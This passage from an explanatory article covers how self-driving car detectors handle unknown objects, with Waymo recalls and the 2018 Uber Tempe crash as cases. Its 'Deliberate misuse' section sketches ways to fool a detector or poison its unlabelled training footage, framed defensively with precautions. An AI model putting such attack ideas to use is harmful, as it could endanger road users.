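Developers don't need labels to monitor the share of boxes that the filter rejects. In the model, this share rises from about 5% to 27% at night. A jump like this is a useful warning, but developers can't tell from it whether the light has changed or the car has encountered a herd of deer. To correct the threshold, they need known objects from the new conditions, and someone should check them. If they use everything the detector labels as a car or a pedestrian, some of those labels will be wrong, and the errors will loosen the threshold just as unlabelled camels can in the Pascal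 VOC test images.

### Objects without a box

A rejection filter runs only after the detector has drawn a box. In the street-scene tests by Ilyas and colleagues, an ordinary detector drew boxes on about a quarter of the hazards in the RoadObstacle set. If those boxes went through a filter with STUD's FPR95, it would catch between 22% and 48% of them. Of 100 hazards, about 75 would have no box, 13 to 19 would have a box with a wrong label, and only 6 to 12 would be marked as unknown. These figures are rough because they combine different detectors and test images, but missing boxes clearly account for more of the missed hazards than the filter's errors do.

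Training can also replace one hazard with another. Wu and colleagues' extra training, for example, reduces the number of wrong labels by removing the boxes that carried them, so the detector no longer reports those objects. In a car, that is an improvement only if something else detects them.

Radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, can detect a solid object of any class because the object reflects the signal. But the software can still misjudge whether the reflection comes from something dangerous.

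After an accident, it can be hard for outsiders to tell whether the car missed the object or reacted badly to it. In 2025, Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in the United States, recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles after collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, records 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, with no injuries. Waymo attributed them to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to how the system responded, and gave no further cause.

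The filing does not show that the software lacked a class for the chain across the driveway, although a chain sounds like a typical unknown object. The same caution applies to the wider investigation, which NHTSA closed in July 2025. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reports that the agency had noted several collisions with "clearly visible objects". A car can still miss, misname or misjudge an object that a person can see clearly.

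### Deliberate misuse

Someone may also exploit the detector's weakness on purpose. Wu and colleagues point out that an object outside the class list can be enough to cause a confident false detection, so an attacker needs neither access to the training data nor subtle changes to the image.

A rejection filter makes it harder to pass off an unknown object as a known one, but FPR95 overstates the protection against someone trying to do so. FPR95 is the share of unknown test objects that the filter wrongly accepts when it is set to accept 95% of known objects. Those test objects weren't chosen to fool the filter, and a person who can try several objects needs only one to be accepted.

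An attacker can also exploit the filter by making a known object, such as a car or pedestrian, look strange enough that the filter rejects its label. Software that discards rejected boxes will then ignore the object. Keeping the box after a rejection removes most of the benefit of such an attack.

Unlabelled training footage is another possible weak point, because STUD turns regions of it into outliers without anyone looking at them. Someone who added misleading material could teach the detector to treat part of a known class as unknown. Du and colleagues didn't test this, and the annotated collections they used leave little opportunity for such tampering. The risk is greater for a developer who downloads public videos or collects footage from a large fleet. Sensible precautions are to record where each video came from and to test the detector on a fixed, trusted set of images after every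 training run, to see whether it rejects any known class more often than before.

### A label that kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle was driving itself when it killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's accident report, the sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

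The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It used the label and the object's tracking history, the list of places where the system had already detected it, to predict where the object would go. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using that history. It assumed that an object labelled "other" was stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the vehicle's path.

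| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane |
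| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's path |

The woman was walking steadily across the road, and even a few successive positions would have shown this. But each time the software changed her label, it treated her as a new object with no earlier positions. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict any movement, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. The NTSB also notes that the software made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the loss of her earlier positions was only part of the problem.

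The software limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Under those limits, the Volvo needed roughly 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, so it had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before the impact. At that moment, the software was treating the woman as a bicycle in the next lane.

Uber's self-driving system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its limits. It then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. After the delay, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The Volvo hit her at 39 mph.

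The changing labels contributed to the crash, but the NTSB named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

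A better score for unknown objects would probably not have helped. The woman belonged to a known class, although she was an unusual example because she was pushing a bicycle. If a filter had correctly rejected the label "vehicle", the software would presumably have labelled her "other", which it handled worst. A score close to the threshold could even have made matters worse by switching her between known and unknown from frame to frame, since each switch would have erased her tracking history.

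Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes a simulation in which Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of the software. The newer version would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, but it also recognised the woman as a pedestrian, so the simulation doesn't show how much the retained history contributed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, although its test vehicles were by then driving at no more than 25 mph.

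### After the word "unknown"

Deleting the box is the simplest response to a rejection and also the most dangerous. In the nuImages example, about 92% of the rejected boxes contain known objects, so an object whose "pedestrian" label is rejected is still quite likely to be a pedestrian. The car should keep the box, the position and the tracking history, and continue to give the object as much room as it would give a pedestrian. The rejection should only stop the car from relying on the label, for example to predict how the object will behave.

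The car can instead predict the object's movement from its recent positions, with a wide margin for changes in speed and direction. Until it has enough positions, it shouldn't assume the object is stationary, as the software in Tempe did.

How strongly the car should react depends on how much harm a false alarm causes. The nuImages figures imply about 11 false alarms for every correct one, so a reaction is worthwhile only if it prevents more than 11 times as much harm in a real case as it causes in a false alarm. With the COCO figures, the ratio is about 5. Easing off the accelerator clearly meets this standard. Emergency braking on a busy road may not, unless the object is in the car's path or other sensors confirm the danger. Most flagged objects will be beside the road or in another lane, where the car may only need to keep tracking them.

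A car can also react too mildly to a hazard it has detected. In April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected that the water might be impassable but continued at a lower speed. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and, as a temporary fix, restricted where and when its cars drive when the risk of flooding is higher. This works only for hazards that a company can predict from the weather or a map, so it wouldn't help with a sofa that has just fallen off a lorry.

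Another Waymo recall, of 3,871 vehicles, followed several incidents in which cars drove into freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that the cars failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The new software slows the car when it detects a possible construction zone, rather than waiting until it is certain. Waymo also expanded the remote help its staff can give.

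These changes didn't end the problem. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that in November 2026 Waymo issued a further recall over closed freeway lanes and stopped driving on US freeways while it worked on a fix. A separate recall on the same day followed a collision involving a car that had obeyed a police officer's directions before something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Neither recall was about an unknown object, but the collision suggests that a system needs to remember an object while it is briefly out of sight, just as it should when the object's label changes.

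Handing the decision to a person has limits too. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to respond. A remote assistant needs time to look at the scene, and a car travelling at 40 mph covers about 180 metres in ten seconds. The car therefore has to slow down before it gets an answer, so it still needs a safe response of its own.

People can be more useful afterwards, when there is no time pressure, by reviewing the flagged objects and labelling the real unknowns for the next round of training. With the nuImages figures, they would look at about 11 known objects for each unknown one, which is tedious but feasible. They would still miss the other 15 or 16 unknown detections that the filter accepted, and every object that never got a box. To find those, a developer has to search the recordings in some other way, such as by looking for moments when the car or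 a passenger braked unexpectedly.
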